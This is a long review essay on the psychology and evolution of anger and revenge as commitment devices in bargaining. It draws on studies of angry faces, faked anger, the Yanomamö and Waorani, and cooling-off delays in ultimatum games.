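Sell, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) give a different explanation of the angry face in *The human anger face evolved to enhance cues of strength*. They think people lower their brows and push out their chins to look more formidable, as other animals do when they bare their fangs or raise their fur in a conflict. They see anger as a way of bargaining, in which people who can do more harm are in a better position. They agree that the angry face is a signal, but disagree with the common view that any distinctive expression would have worked as well.

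If the anger expression serves to make a person look stronger, each part of it should do so by itself. Sell and colleagues tested this with a computer-generated face of an average 20-year-old European man. For each of seven features of the expression, such as a lowered brow or a widened nose, they made one face with that feature and one with its opposite. They asked 141 students which of the two men looked physically stronger. Between 71% and 94% chose the angry version, depending on the feature.

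According to another theory, the angry face evolved to make people look more mature. When 31 other students judged which face was older, only four of the seven features made the man look older. Sell and colleagues then repeated both tests with the face of a 60-year-old. Six of the seven features still made him look stronger, but only two made him look older, and three made him look younger.

These are large effects, but the faces in each pair differed twice as much as an angry face would from a neutral one, because the comparison face was changed in the opposite direction. The raters also judged only male faces and were not under threat themselves.

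A stronger person can do more damage by carrying out a threat, while a more resolute person is more likely to carry it out. Strength should not have mattered in the experiment with the actress, because anyone can reject an online offer and the proposer loses the same amount whoever rejects it. Strength therefore doesn't easily explain why her anger raised offers, unless people react to angry faces the same way even when nobody can hit them. But resolve alone doesn't explain why an angry face looks the way it does.

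In the opinion article *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, Zhang (2018) proposes that an angry face is frightening because it suggests both how much force the person could use and that they are ready to use it. Bodybuilders on stage make themselves look as strong as possible, but they don't frighten the audience because nobody expects them to attack. Zhang's proposal seems plausible, but the article offers no new experiment.

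### When an angry face lowers the offer

In other experiments, people have offered less to angry-looking responders. Ferracci, Giuliani and colleagues (2021), in *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, had 115 people make offers to 48 responders after seeing their photographs. Offers out of €1 averaged about 34.1 cents to angry faces, 34.6 to neutral ones and 35 to happy ones. The differences were statistically significant but tiny, and the money was hypothetical.

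Majidi and Borhani (2025), in *The Impact of Threatening Facial Expressions on Negotiation*, found a larger gap when they asked 50 students to imagine managing a chain of clothing shops and to offer each of several marketers a share of the profits. The students offered an average of 22.4% to marketers with threatening faces and 26.2% to those with less threatening faces. Majidi and Borhani made the faces by altering neutral photographs with software, so the students were reacting to facial structure rather than to an expression of anger at something they had done.

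The lack of a demand probably explains much of the difference from the 2014 experiment, where the actress's written message told proposers what they had to do to avoid a rejection. Without a demand, an angry face before any offer may just suggest an unpleasant person. Lelieveld and colleagues, cited in both papers, found that people conceded more when the other side was angry about their offer but not when the anger was directed at them personally. This resembles Hirshleifer's point that you have no reason to comply with someone who will be hostile whatever you do.

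### Faking it

The actress in the 2014 study was only posing, and Reed told the Association for Psychological Science that the researchers were surprised her expression worked "even though it was literally faked." This is awkward for Reed's argument that angry faces are believable because people find it harder to control their expressions than their words. If an actress can get higher offers without being angry, perhaps any responder with some acting talent can too, and proposers should then learn to ignore angry faces.

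In the Tilburg study, the researchers also filmed the responders before the game as they acted out a series of emotions, including ten seconds of anger. According to the software, the people who later accepted €2 acted just as angry as those who later rejected it. Observers who watched clips of this acted anger didn't do significantly better than chance at picking out the rejecters. So among ordinary people, posing as angry doesn't seem to be a skill that only the vengeful have.

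People exaggerate their anger when it might help them. In an experiment by Andrade and Ho, participants overstated their anger to their opponents when a final offer was still to come (described in Van Dijk et al., 2018). Andrade and Ho called this "gaming" emotions.

Whether showing anger in a negotiation works may depend on how convincing the anger is. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), by Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Gerben Van Kleef, compares surface acting, which means showing anger one doesn't feel, with deep acting, which means working up the feeling as well. In one experiment, students played the seller of a used car and believed they were negotiating by video link. The buyer was an actor the researchers had filmed making the same offer in different ways. The sellers demanded more when he faked anger than when he showed no emotion, and demanded least when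 he was really angry. According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, the sellers also found the faked anger less authentic. Côté and colleagues attribute the higher demands to a loss of trust, and the lower ones to the angry buyer seeming tougher. Surface acting also raised demands in a face-to-face experiment.

This supports the idea that anger has to be real, or at least look real, to help a bargainer. But it doesn't follow that the anger has to be spontaneous, because the deep-acting buyer made himself angry on purpose. Someone who can do this has a kind of commitment device, if the anger lasts long enough to make them carry out the threat.

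It is less clear why one actor's posed anger raised offers and another's had the opposite effect. The actress may have been more convincing. Her clips were also brief and came with a written message, whereas the buyer delivered his own offer, which gave the sellers more to judge.

Faking anger can also harm negotiators after a deal. In four studies, *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (2016) found that feigned anger brought negotiators little benefit and did lasting damage, because it provoked real anger in the other side and reduced trust. The researchers argue that faking had looked effective in earlier experiments because a computer program or a confederate conveyed the anger. *It doesn’t pay to play angry when negotiating*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, adds that people whose counterparts had feigned anger were more likely to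 shirk or renege when carrying out the agreement. Some people who had feigned anger felt guilty, and *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* reports the same guilt in three further studies.

People can fake angry faces, but Zhang suggests two limits on faking that could help keep them honest. Real anger is tiring, so a person in poor condition may not be able to sustain a convincing display. Bluffing is also dangerous, as the biologist Magnus Enquist showed in a model of animal fights. In the model, weak animals can freely give the same fierce signal as strong ones. A weak animal that bluffs will drive off other weak animals, but a strong opponent will answer with the fierce signal and attack. If the harm from being attacked outweighs the gains from successful bluffs, the weak animal does better to signal honestly. If the same is true of people, angry faces should provoke more aggression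 from physically strong men than from weak ones, but Zhang knew of no test of this.

Faces seem to be a poor guide to who will retaliate. People sometimes concede more to an angry face, but the evidence that they can identify retaliators from a calm one is limited to a study with only 20 rejecters, in which they did slightly better than guessing. Typed messages were more informative in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, where people who had made threats were much more likely to punish. People who know each other can also go by past behaviour, and someone dealing with a program may be able to inspect its code.

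## When a vengeful disposition pays, and why it is paired with forgiveness

A vengeful person loses something with every act of revenge. Player 2 gives up $3 when he punishes a grab, and Frank's briefcase owner ends up $100 poorer by suing. Natural selection could have favoured such a temper only if, over a lifetime, it prevented more harm to its owner than the revenge caused him. That depends on how many people know about the temper and on whether its owner can drop a grudge that is no longer useful.

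### Revenge, forgiveness and what tips the balance

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that natural selection gave people one psychological system for revenge and another for forgiveness. Their argument starts from the welfare tradeoff ratio, which is how much one person values another's welfare relative to their own. If you value my welfare half as much as your own, you will take $1 for yourself as long as it costs me no more than $2. If you take $1 and it costs me $10, I learn that you value my welfare at most a tenth as much as your own. I teach you to be more careful with me by hurting you back.

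Retaliation deters you from harming me again only if you conclude that I would retaliate again. If you gain 2 by harming me and I then make you lose 3, you come out behind, but you have no reason to stop unless you expect the same response next time. Bystanders can also learn to expect retaliation from me without suffering it themselves.

McCullough and colleagues cite several experiments in which the prospect of retaliation changed behaviour. In the ultimatum game, proposers typically offer about 40% of the money, but people give away only about 28% when the recipient cannot reject the split. In a 1977 experiment by Diamond, a confederate harshly criticised male students' essays, and a day later the students gave the confederate what they thought were electric shocks. Those who expected to swap places afterwards gave weaker shocks. Molm analysed five studies in which pairs of people dealt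 with each other 250 times. Pairs who punished in response to a bad turn rewarded each other more, while pairs who punished regardless of what the partner had done rewarded each other less. This fits Hirshleifer's distinction between anger at an offence and hatred that nothing can appease.

These experiments show that people fear retaliation, but not that retaliators end up better off. In other experiments that McCullough and colleagues cite, punishment made partners more cooperative, but its cost cancelled the gains.

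Revenge can also provoke counter-revenge. When two players each copy the other's last move, a single hostile move can lock them into a cycle of retaliation. Strategies that sometimes cooperate after a hostile move can escape the cycle, and they get more cooperation from real people when mistakes are possible. If the offender is a brother, a friend or a trading partner, the avenger also loses the future benefits of the relationship. McCullough and colleagues think this loss is probably the main disadvantage of revenge, and that forgiveness evolved to avoid it.

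By forgiveness they mean dropping the wish for revenge and showing the offender a willingness to continue the relationship if the harm isn't repeated. Someone who puts up with harm because they are too weak to retaliate has not forgiven in this sense. Revenge makes an offender wary of the avenger, whereas forgiveness is an attempt to make the offender care about the victim.

On this account, the choice between revenge and forgiveness depends on estimates of how likely the offender is to do further harm and how much the relationship is worth. Suppose a supplier has cheated you, and spending $50 on retaliation would prevent another $300 of cheating. If you have no other use for the supplier, retaliation is worth it. If the supplier's business is worth $1,000 to you and retaliation would end it, forgiving is better. And if an apology convinces you that you stand to lose only another $40, revenge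 isn't worth $50 even if you have no other use for the supplier.

Anger therefore ends under certain conditions. People forgive more readily when the harm was unintended, or when the offender apologises and makes amends. Admitting guilt without apologising or making amends can make them less forgiving, perhaps because it confirms that the harm was intended. In some societies, the parties to a feud hand over weapons when they reconcile. McCullough and colleagues followed people for 100 days after someone had hurt them, and those who valued the relationship more forgave faster. This held after accounting for how close they felt to the offender and whether the offender had apologised, though all these measures were self-reported.

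The same temper makes a threat more believable to some people than to others. A friend or business partner has more reason than a stranger to expect that a threat won't be carried out, and someone who has already defied a threat can still try to apologise.

In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, the philosopher Wiegman doubts that revenge began as deterrence. If anger depends on judging how much an offender values you, an angry animal must be able to tell intended harm from accidents, and few species besides humans have shown this ability. Yet many animals seem to retaliate, and male rats fight intruders on their territory. Wiegman suggests that payback began with simple contests over resources, in which rivals hold out until one gives up. This might explain why people get furious with vending machines, which can't intend harm. The same anger may still have helped people deter each other later.

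### Feelings choose and payoffs select

In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach, a way to model how preferences evolve. People in such a model do whatever their feelings make most attractive, but how many descendants or imitators they have depends only on their material gains. Revenge can therefore feel worthwhile to an angry person even when it leaves them with fewer descendants or imitators.

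Take the deterrence game again, and suppose that some Player 2s are vengeful and always punish a grab, while others are calm and always accept one. Player 1s care only about money. The average winnings of each kind of Player 2 depend on what Player 1 knows:

| | Player 1 can see which kind he is | She can't, and most are calm | She can't, and most are vengeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vengeful Player 2 | $13 | $0 | $13 |
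| Calm Player 2 | $3 | $3 | $13 |

If Player 1 can see whether Player 2 is vengeful or calm, she shares with him if he is vengeful and grabs if he is calm. Vengeful people earn $10 more than calm people, so their numbers grow until nearly everyone is vengeful. They rarely have to punish anyone.

If Player 1 can't see Player 2's temper, she treats every Player 2 alike. As before, she shares only if the chance of punishment is above about 59%. If fewer than 59% of Player 2s are vengeful, she grabs, leaving the vengeful ones with nothing and the calm ones with $3, so a few vengeful people in a calm population die out. If more than 59% are vengeful, she shares with everyone, and the calm ones benefit from a deterrent they do nothing to maintain. Suppose that 5% of Player 1s still grab by mistake. Vengeful Player 2s then earn $12.35 on average and calm ones $12.50, so vengefulness slowly becomes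 rarer. Once it falls below 59%, every Player 1 grabs and vengefulness disappears.

In most real cases, Player 1 can sometimes, but not always, tell that Player 2 is vengeful. Suppose vengeful people are rare, and Player 1 recognises one with probability d and otherwise grabs. A vengeful Player 2 then faces the same gamble as one who commits to a threat, and does better than a calm Player 2 if d is above about 23%. With the other stakes that Dufwenberg and colleagues used, the threshold is 9% when punishing costs Player 2 $1 and 33% when it costs $5.

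Observers of the Tilburg photographs picked out the rejecter 54.8% of the time, the rate they would have reached by recognising the rejecter in about 10% of the pairs and guessing in the rest. At that rate of recognition, a vengeful face is worth having only where the avenger loses very little by taking revenge. The example also leaves out counter-revenge, which would increase the losses from a hot temper.

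### Do avengers leave more children?

The best-known evidence that vengeful men do better comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988). Chagnon had spent 23 years studying the Yanomamö, a people of about 15,000 in Venezuela and Brazil who had no courts or formal laws, and concentrated on 12 villages with 1,394 inhabitants. A Yanomamö man who has killed must go through a purification ritual, and others then call him an *unokai*. The 132 living unokais aged 25 or over made up 44% of the men of that age. Unokais had more than twice as many wives as other men and three times as many children.

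Chagnon thought that men who avenged their relatives found it easier to marry, and that kin groups known for swift retaliation suffered fewer attacks. In one case, raiders killed a village headman in January 1965, and his demoralised group refused to retaliate for about a year. It sought refuge with its neighbours, who thought it cowardly and seduced or abducted some of its women. The group recovered its standing only after a series of revenge raids.

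The comparison of wives and children is confounded by age, because older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. The numbers below come from Natural Born Nonkillers' *The discussion* (2011), which reproduces a 2008 exchange between Chagnon and the anthropologist Douglas Fry.

| Estimated age | Killers | Other men | Share who had killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 | 5 | 78 | 6% |
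| 25 to 30 | 14 | 58 | 19% |
| 31 to 40 | 43 | 61 | 41% |
| Over 41 | 75 | 46 | 62% |

More than half of the killers were in the oldest group, compared with 19% of the other men. Chagnon compared men within each age group, but Fry pointed out that the oldest group spans about 33 years, so the killers in it may be much older than the other men in it. Fry calculated that age alone accounts for 56% of the killers' advantage, and that age and headman status together could account for all of it. Chagnon replied that this calculation assumes ages are spread evenly within each group. They probably aren't, because the Yanomamö don't count their ages and Chagnon had to estimate them by looking at people.

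The correction for headmen is more doubtful. Headmen have more wives and children, and 12 of the 13 in the sample had killed. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* objects that if men in practice become headmen by killing, leaving headmen out hides one way that killing leads to more wives and children.

Chagnon also counted only the children of living fathers, although raiders often targeted war leaders. *Singing to the Plants* (2009) points out that this leaves out men whose violence got them killed, along with their children. A man could also become an unokai without killing anyone himself, because everyone who shoots an arrow into the victim goes through the ritual, and in one case 15 men did. Albert, in *On Yanomami Warfare*, disputed that being an unokai brought men more children at all. Ferguson (2015), in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, rejects the larger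 claim that competition over reproduction drives Yanomamö war. Kim Hill, a human evolutionary ecologist who supports Chagnon, calls Chagnon's study "preliminary and suggestive", which seems right. Living killers probably did have more children than other men of the same age, but the difference was smaller than threefold, and nobody knows how counting the dead men would change it.

In 2009, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues published a study designed to avoid these problems. They worked with the Waorani of Ecuador, who once had the highest homicide rate anthropologists had recorded. They interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors, living and dead. They then ranked the men by the number of raids they had joined and compared men of similar ages. Men who had joined more raids had fewer children and fewer surviving children at every age, and they didn't have more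 wives. Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* describes this as the opposite of what Chagnon had found.

One weakness of the Waorani evidence is that it relies on old people's memories of raids decades earlier, though the researchers could compare accounts. According to the University of Utah, a later analysis by some of the same researchers reduced 550 reports from 1917 to 1970 to 49 separate raids involving 81 people. A few extreme men may also have strongly influenced the result. *When cooperation begets cooperation* notes that two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of the raids, and that their enemies eventually killed both of them in revenge.

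Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the Yanomamö and the Waorani differ in how their wars end. Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani had no custom of stopping once the deaths on each side were roughly equal, because each side wanted to eliminate the other. If that is right, revenge was worthwhile only where people also had a way to stop fighting, as McCullough and colleagues would expect.

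The studies also made different comparisons. Chagnon compared men who had killed with men who hadn't, and 60% of the unokais had taken part in only one killing. Beckerman and colleagues compared keen raiders with less keen ones. A man could therefore do best by fighting occasionally, and Chagnon made a similar point in his reply to Ferguson. Traditions of Conflict reports that among the Nyangatom, East African herders, men who joined more stealth raids had more children, but men who joined more open battles did not.

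None of this tests very directly whether a vengeful temper deters people. Men also went on raids to capture women, so a keen raider may have been greedy rather than vengeful. And Yanomamö raiders usually killed the first man they met in the enemy village, so a reputation for revenge would protect the whole village, including men who never fought. Comparing killers with peaceful men in the same village would miss this benefit. A more useful test would be whether villages that retaliated quickly suffered fewer attacks later. The Yanomamö told Chagnon that they did, but the main evidence is those statements and cases like the one from 1965.

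### Punishing in secret and feeling worse afterwards

People take revenge even when it can't deter anyone, which seems odd if revenge exists to deter. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) let people pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had behaved badly and would never find out about the punishment. Both victims and bystanders often paid.

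McCullough and colleagues answer this kind of finding by arguing that the revenge system evolved among people who kept meeting each other, and that it still runs in one-off encounters. They count aggression towards a bad driver as revenge even if the two people will never see each other again. Wiegman makes the related point that the function of a motive needn't be the aim of the person who has it. Someone in a rage wants to hurt the offender and may not be thinking about the future at all. This also makes anger useful as a commitment, because a person who first checked whether anyone would find out would be making the kind of calculation that leads Player 2 to take the $3.

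This answer is hard to disprove, since it allows people to punish whether or not punishment deters. The theory does predict more revenge when there is more to gain from it, for instance when others are watching. One study found that an argument between two men in the street was twice as likely to turn violent if a third person was present. But in some other studies, an audience made no difference.

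Another objection is that revenge disappoints the people who take it. APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011) describes a 2008 experiment by Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert. The researchers put people in groups of four, gave each person a dollar, and let them keep it or put it in a common pot. They then added 40% to the pot and divided it equally among the four. If three people contributed and one didn't, the contributors each ended up with $1.05 and the free rider with $2.05.

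The researchers secretly controlled the free rider in every group. Some participants could pay a small fee to reduce the free rider's earnings, others could not, and a third set only predicted how they would feel if they could punish. The punishers felt worse than the third set had predicted, and worse than the people who had been unable to punish. Ten minutes later, they were still brooding about the free rider more than the others were. Carlsmith thought that people who couldn't take revenge had to move on to something else.

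This has a limited effect on credibility, because whether Player 2 carries out a threat depends on how he expects to feel afterward, and people expected revenge to feel good. In a Swiss study from 2004, a brain region that responds to rewards became active while people who had been cheated were considering whether to punish. But if revenge regularly disappointed people, those who had experienced it might learn to expect less from it, and their threats would become less believable.

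The punishers in that experiment also got no reply from the free rider. In a study by Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues, participants earned raffle tickets with a partner who then took nearly all of them. The participants could take tickets back and send the partner a message. Those whose partner admitted in a reply that he had brought this on himself were more satisfied than people who had taken no revenge, but those who got an indignant reply were not. McCullough concludes in *What Does Revenge Want?* that revenge satisfies people when the offender has learned a lesson from it, as one would expect if revenge evolved to deter. This could also explain why the punishers in the earlier experiment kept brooding, since they could not know whether the free rider had learned anything.

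### Honour without anger

The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Norms of Revenge* (1990) that norms of honour do more than emotion to drive revenge. Under such norms, a man who lets an injury pass loses the respect of his neighbours, so he may take revenge to avoid disgrace even when he is not angry. His threat would then be credible because of what other people will think if he backs down.

Some of Chagnon's observations support this. Men sometimes dropped out of raids, saying that they were sick or had stepped on a thorn, and a few admitted privately that they had been frightened. Men who dropped out often got a reputation for cowardice, and other men insulted them and gave more sexual attention to their wives. Some of those who did go were probably more afraid of the ridicule than angry with the enemy.

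But norms and emotions can work together. *The two faces of revenge* (2009) argues that anger alone is not enough, because rational self-interest weakens the link between feeling vengeful and acting on it. Norms of honour strengthen that link. They also seem to be most common where people most need deterrence. Broadstreet, a blog, reports that blood revenge is more common in societies without institutionalised justice, and that in simulations honour cultures emerge more easily when law enforcement is unreliable. So the norms, like the emotion, may exist because they deter.

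Yanomamö custom also renewed the anger. The word *hushuwo* describes the feelings of the bereaved, and Chagnon translates it as "anger verging on violence". After the headman was killed in 1965, his village kept his ashes in small gourds, and the women drank a little before each revenge raid to make the raiders hushuwo. Ten years later the villagers still had several gourds of ashes and were still raiding the group that had killed him, which by then lived nearly four days' walk away.

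## How anger fades before the threat is carried out

The Yanomamö villagers had to renew their anger before each raid because anger wears off. The wish to punish is usually strongest just after an offence, and many threats take time to carry out. A union may have to hold a ballot before it strikes, and Frank's briefcase owner has to wait for a court date. In the meantime the threatener may calm down and decide that punishment isn't worth it. Anyone who expects this has a reason to defy the threat and then stall.

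In the frustration model, Player 2 answers a grab straight away, but we can add a clock. Suppose he was certain that Player 1 would share, his θ is 0.03, and his anger halves every ten minutes (a figure made up for this example). Right after a grab that leaves Player 1 with $17, he would give up as much as 0.03 × 10 × 17 = $5.10 to punish her. Punishing costs him $3, so he does it. Ten minutes later he would give up only $2.55, so he takes the money. In general, he stays willing to punish for

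half-life × log₂(what he would give up at first ÷ what punishing costs him)

At the five stakes that Dufwenberg and colleagues used, this gives:

| Punishing costs him | He would give up at first | He stays willing to punish for about |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $5.70 | 25 minutes |
| $2 | $5.40 | 14 minutes |
| $3 | $5.10 | 8 minutes |
| $4 | $4.80 | 3 minutes |
| $5 | $4.50 | not at all |

A threat stays credible longer when it is cheap to carry out. In the $3 game, Player 1 can grab safely if she can keep Player 2 from responding for eight minutes.

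### Ten minutes and a questionnaire

Evidence that people cool this quickly comes from the ultimatum game. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60 to 80% after waiting about ten minutes.

In an experiment reported in a 2010 working paper, Grimm and Mengel assigned 168 students at Maastricht University to two versions of the ultimatum game, with 42 responders in each. The proposer divided €10, and the responder saw the offer immediately. In one version, responders decided before filling in a questionnaire. In the other, the questionnaire came first, which delayed the decision by 10 minutes and 14 seconds on average. Without the delay, responders rejected every €1 offer and accepted only 16% of €2 offers. With it, they accepted 66% of €1 offers and 75% of €2 offers. The delay made no significant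 difference to how often they accepted larger offers.

The researchers used three questionnaires, in case the questions themselves affected people. One asked about things like favourite colours, another resembled an intelligence test, and the third asked for opinions on social justice. Responders behaved much the same whichever questionnaire they got.

The percentages come from few people. Espinosa and Kovářík (2015), in *Prosocial behavior and gender*, reanalysed the published data and report an overall acceptance rate of 73.8% without a delay, which means only 11 of 42 responders rejected their offer. The gap between responders with and without a delay is wide enough that it is still probably not due to chance (p = 0.0008 for offers of €2 or less), but its true size is uncertain.

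The published data also include a version in which responders answered immediately and could change their answer after the questionnaire. They rejected significantly fewer offers the second time, so some of them relented within minutes.

Espinosa and Kovářík found that the delay affected only men, but their data include few women: 19 of the 84 people without a delay and 26 of the 132 with one. That 84 equals the total number of students in the no-delay version in 2010, half of whom were proposers. If the reanalysis counted proposers too, it had even fewer female responders.

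### A night's sleep

In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) gave responders a day to reconsider their answers. The 1,250 participants played online, and proposers could either split 10 units equally or keep 8 and offer 2. Responders first answered without knowing that they could change their minds. The researchers then told them that they would get an email 24 hours later with a chance to do so, and that the proposer would learn only their final answer.

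In the cash version, each unit was worth €1. In the other version, each unit was a ticket in a lottery with six prizes of €500. There were 3,000 tickets, so a ticket was also worth €1 on average, but people often prefer a small chance of a large prize to its average value. The researchers used the lottery as an affordable imitation of high stakes. These are the results for responders who got the 8/2 offer:

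| | Cash | Lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Responders | 94 | 112 |
| Rejected at first | 40 (42.6%) | 31 (27.7%) |
| Rejected a day later | 37 (39.4%) | 23 (20.5%) |
| Switched from rejecting to accepting | 9 | 11 |
| Switched from accepting to rejecting | 6 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off reduces rejections when the stakes seem high, but the evidence is weaker than that sounds. Of those who rejected at first, 9 of 40 relented in the cash version and 11 of 31 in the lottery version, which is not a large difference with so few people. Total rejections in the cash version barely changed, partly because six people switched from accepting to rejecting. The fall in the lottery version is statistically significant in the researchers' one-sided test (P = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The 2008 abstract says that cooling off "significantly" reduced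 rejections, but the summary of the published version, *Cooling Off in Negotiations* by Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler, omits the word.

The pause also did not change what a proposer should offer. Offering 2 pays better than offering 5 if the chance of rejection is below 37.5%. On both days, the rejection rate was above this in the cash version and below it in the lottery version. In the Maastricht experiment, by contrast, the most profitable offer was €5 without a delay and €1 with one.

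### Why ten minutes did more than a day

The size of the stakes can't explain why the two studies disagree, because the Maastricht students played for small sums of cash and still relented. The frustration model also doesn't predict that higher stakes help people relent. If every sum in the game doubles, the cost of punishing doubles, but the anger term quadruples because it multiplies the disappointment by the other player's winnings, and both have doubled.

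Responders in the online experiment had already given an answer and may not have wanted to contradict themselves, so Oechssler and colleagues say the true effect of cooling off may be larger than they measured. But the Maastricht responders who could revise their answers had also answered once already, and enough of them changed their minds to make a significant difference.

What people do while they wait may matter more than the delay itself. *Retribution and emotional regulation* (Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments on delay, which reduced punishment by reducing negative emotions, but the effect depended on what people were thinking about. Delay led people to punish less if they had a distracting task and more if they brooded on their feelings, and it had no effect on those who tried to see the event in a different light. Even a questionnaire about social justice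 is a distraction. Someone who goes home for a day may forget about the offer, or may spend the evening thinking about it.

Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found fewer rejections after a delay, and people who waited reported more satisfaction and less disappointment. But the more satisfied people were more likely to reject, the opposite of what we would expect if they had relented because they felt better.

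A delay might also work by giving people time to think about the money. In the online experiment, responders to 8/2 offers reported about as much anger in the lottery version as in the cash version. Nine of the 11 people who relented in the lottery version said roughly that two tickets were better than none. One responder first rejected the offer to get back at the proposer, but wrote that "in the end, reason implied my change of mind." These people may still have been angry but cared more about the tickets.

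Other studies of delay have had mixed results. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001), in *Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game*, had already tested a one-hour delay. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, counted eight earlier studies of time and ultimatum game decisions. Some found more acceptance after longer delays, and others found no effect. They point to differences in sample size, offers and length of delay. They also note that some experimenters asked people to reconsider, which makes people more likely to change their answer whether or not they have calmed down.

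### Punishment that outlasts anger

In the online experiment, 31 of the 40 people who rejected the cash offer and 20 of the 31 who rejected the lottery tickets made the same choice a day later. Someone may turn down €2 out of fury or because of a settled rule against accepting that kind of treatment. A threat made in fury weakens with time, but someone with a settled rule can carry out theirs just as well next week, and can say so in advance without predicting their own mood.

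The repeated rejections don't prove that these people were following a rule. They may have wanted to be consistent, or they may still have been angry, since responders who got the unfair offer reported more anger when they made their final decision than those who got the equal one. The Tilburg students who said in advance that they would reject €2 are better evidence, because they committed themselves to punishing before anyone had offended them.

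Psychologists disagree about whether anger or selfishness is the impulse that self-control restrains. Some think people have an angry urge to reject unfair offers, which they restrain on reflection. Grimm and Mengel think their results support this view. Others think people have a selfish urge to take the money and need self-control to stick to a norm of fairness. Ferguson and colleagues cite studies in which disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in self-control, made people accept more unfair offers. If the second view is right, a tired or distracted threatener should be more likely to back down.

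Ferguson and colleagues tested the two views by having 204 students respond to 64 offers to split £10, with an enforced wait of 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before each answer. Most students rejected the 90/10 offers however long they waited. They seemed to accept the mildly unfair 60/40 offers after short waits and reject them slightly more often after longer ones, though this pattern was weak. Neither view predicts both results. Fifteen seconds is probably too short for anger to fade, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooling off.

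People also seem to keep punishing severe unfairness after longer waits. *An Experiment on Waiting Time and Punishing Behavior* (Galeotti, 2013) used the power-to-take game, in which one player announces what share of the other's money they will take, and the other can destroy some of that money before it is taken. Waiting made people less likely to destroy money overall, but those who had waited longer reacted more strongly to the size of the share being taken.

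This may have as much to do with the cost of punishing as with fairness, because punishing a greedier taker costs the victim less. If the taker is going to take 80%, destroying €1 costs the victim 20 cents and the taker 80 cents. At 30%, it costs the victim 70 cents and the taker 30. In *Do Negative Emotions Explain Punishment in Power-to-Take Game Experiments?*, Galeotti attributes about 70% of the punishment in earlier experiments of this kind to the way the game sets up punishment rather than to negative emotions, though emotions still played an important role in the rest. Perhaps the people who waited had become calm enough to compare costs, and some of them still thought revenge was worth the money.

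### Playing for time

A delay can help both players after an offence has been committed. Cooling-off periods, which are common in labour law, give them time to undo the threatener's commitment. A delay can also give the offender time to apologise, which makes forgiveness more likely. But if both players know about the delay beforehand, it weakens the threat. The Maastricht proposers knew whether responders would have to wait, and they made somewhat lower offers when there was a wait. The difference in the share of offers of €0 or €1 was close to significant (p = 0.06). Responders still earned slightly more on average when they had to wait, because they turned down less money.

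Someone who wants to defy a threat can create the delay by being hard to reach, asking for a meeting or promising an answer by the end of the month. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when people can't react until Monday. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that stalling works best if the other person has something else to think about. If they brood, or see the stalling as a further insult, the delay could make them more likely to punish.

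Anger may keep fading for weeks. In *Reciprocity Under Brief and Long-Time Delays*, Gagnon and Noussair (2020) compared how hard people chose to work within a few hours of learning their wage and several weeks later. The link between wages and effort weakened over time, apparently because of the low-paid workers. This suggests that grievances fade, though a worker who slacks off saves effort, while a threatener has to give something up to punish.

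People in these experiments never announced a threat and then had to decide whether to carry it out. A person who has said "I will reject anything below €4" has reasons to follow through, such as wanting to keep their word or not look weak, that may not fade as fast as anger. But carrying out a real threat often costs far more than €2 and may damage a relationship, which gives the person more reason to back down.

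Even if the results carried over directly, they would leave a wide range of estimates for how often people carry out defied threats after a delay. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, Player 2s carried out 43% of the defied threats in the short games. That share would fall to 40% if a delay reduced punishment as little as in the online cash version, to 32% if it had the effect seen in the lottery version, and to about 20% or less if it had the effect seen in the Maastricht experiment. An experiment that made people wait before carrying out an announced threat would narrow that range.

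A threatener who knows their anger will fade can use it while it lasts to do something hard to reverse. Frank's briefcase owner, for example, could pay a lawyer a large nonrefundable fee on the day of the theft. Suing would cost him less from then on, so he might still go through with it after calming down. He could also hand the decision to a program or to someone who was never angry, so that it no longer depends on his anger.

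## How compassion and guilt hold back punishment, and when they drive it

A person who is still angry when the time comes to punish someone may let them off anyway, out of compassion or because they expect to feel guilty about the harm. Compassion is concern for a person who is suffering and a wish to relieve that suffering. Guilt is the unpleasant feeling of having harmed or disappointed someone. Both usually make people less willing to carry out a threat, but each can also make them more willing.

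### The cheater and the crying stranger

In *Compassion for one reduces punishment for another*, Condon and DeSteno (2010) had 44 students each take a maths test alongside two actors, a man and a woman. The experimenter paid each person for every problem they solved, up to 20. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the man shredded his answers in view of the student while the experimenter was out of the room, then said he had solved all 20 problems and collected the full payment. In the third version he didn't cheat.

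The woman then left early. In one of the two cheating versions, she first began to cry, with the help of eye drops, and said that her brother had cancer. In the other versions, she said only that she was late for a medical appointment. Finally, the student prepared a sample for the man to eat in what the experimenter described as a taste test. The instructions were to use hot sauce, and a questionnaire showed that the man strongly disliked spicy food. The researchers measured the punishment by the weight of the sauce.

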